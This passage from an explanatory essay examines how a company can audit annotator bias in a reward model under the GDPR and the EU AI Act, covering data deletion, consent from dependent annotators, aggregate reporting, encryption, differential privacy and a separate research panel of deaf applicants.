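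### Repeating an audit after deletion

Condition (e) requires the company to delete the traits once it has corrected the bias. The company could argue that a bias isn't corrected until a second audit confirms the correction, which seems fair for one planned round of retraining. Keeping the traits for as long as the product is on sale would be much harder to defend. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on the tension between discrimination law and data protection law, quotes the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which covered monitoring bias as well as detecting and correcting it. The final Act dropped monitoring and added the duty to delete.

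If the company finds no bias to correct, only the retention period limits how long it keeps the data, so it should set that period before it asks annotators for any.

Deleting the list of traits may not be enough, because weights can reveal the same information. If deaf people make up 2% of applicants but seven of the 40 annotators, each deaf annotator gets a weight of about 0.11 and everyone else about 1.19. Anyone who sees the weights can tell who is deaf. The jury method has a bigger problem, because the developer must keep the annotators' traits for as long as it wants to use them to choose juries.

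After deleting the annotators' personal data, the company can keep its calculations, the totals for groups large enough to hide individuals, and the margins of error. Nobody could rerun the original analysis from these, so someone independent should check it before the data is deleted. For the next audit, the company could ask its current annotators about their traits again and have them rank the same 100 pairs. The pool would be partly new, but the results would be comparable.

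### Consent from people who need the work

Explicit consent is another exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, and it lets annotators decide whether to share their data. But consent must be freely given, and the GDPR's recitals warn against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power. Someone who earns most of their income from one vendor may fear that refusing will cost them the next project, even if the vendor promises otherwise. The risk is greatest when the vendor asks for the data in the job application.

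A vendor can make consent more credible by asking after it has assigned the work, offering a "prefer not to say" option, and hiding the answers from whoever allocates tasks. Annotators can also withdraw consent later. If three of seven deaf annotators withdraw, the company may no longer have enough answers to draw conclusions about the group.

It is unclear whether consent would free a high-risk provider from the six conditions. Apart from Articles 4a and 59, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR (Article 2(7)), which suggests consent remains available on the GDPR's own terms. But the amended Article 10(1) includes Article 4a(1) among the quality criteria for data sets, so an authority might expect the provider to meet the conditions anyway. A cautious provider would meet them even with consent, so consent wouldn't solve its problem with the vendor.

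Article 4a doesn't solve the problem of refusals either, because it lets a company process the data without consent but doesn't oblige annotators to answer. Fewer than half of OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors replied to an anonymous survey, and people asked about their health under a traceable code may be even more reluctant. Guessing the missing traits from names or photographs would be inaccurate and hard to defend as strictly necessary.

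### Examining bias without holding the traits

The vendor could do the analysis and report only aggregate results. The company would send it the rankings with annotators identified by code, and the vendor would return the share of each group that preferred each assessment, or the results of a mixed-effects model. The company wouldn't receive anyone's traits, though the vendor would still need a lawful reason to hold them.

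Totals can still reveal one person's choices. If 21 of 40 annotators preferred an assessment in the first report, and 20 of 39 do after the only deaf annotator has left and her rankings have been removed, the company can work out that she preferred it. The vendor could refuse to report on groups of fewer than, say, five people, but the report would then often omit deaf annotators. The vendor also has a commercial interest in showing that its pool is balanced, so the company should specify the calculations in advance.

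With encryption, neither side needs to see the other's data:

1. The vendor encrypts a 1 for each deaf annotator and a 0 for everyone else, and sends the company the results under the annotators' codes.
2. The company picks the codes of annotators who preferred the assessment without the remark about "communication" and adds up their encrypted numbers. Some encryption methods allow this without decrypting anything.
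3. The vendor decrypts the sum and reports how many deaf annotators preferred that assessment.

Neither the company learns which annotators are deaf nor the vendor which outputs each annotator chose. The vendor still has to refuse requests for sums over very few people, or the company could ask about one code at a time and work out who is deaf. Whether the encrypted numbers count as special-category data that the vendor has "transmitted" is also untested.

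The vendor could also add random noise to each total, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in it. This approach, called differential privacy, suits large groups. At a common setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, which is 0.3 percentage points in a group of 500 but 20 points in a group of seven. The vendor has to add more noise if it reports on many pairs.

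For a pool of 40, a separate research panel is probably more practical. The company could recruit 50 deaf warehouse applicants through an association and pay them to rank the shared pairs once. Their consent would be more clearly voluntary because they wouldn't depend on the company for further work, and the panel would be large enough to estimate the group's preferences to within about 14 percentage points. It couldn't show how the few deaf people in the original pool had voted, but the company could compare its reward model's scores with the panel's choices to check whether the scores reflect deaf applicants' objections.
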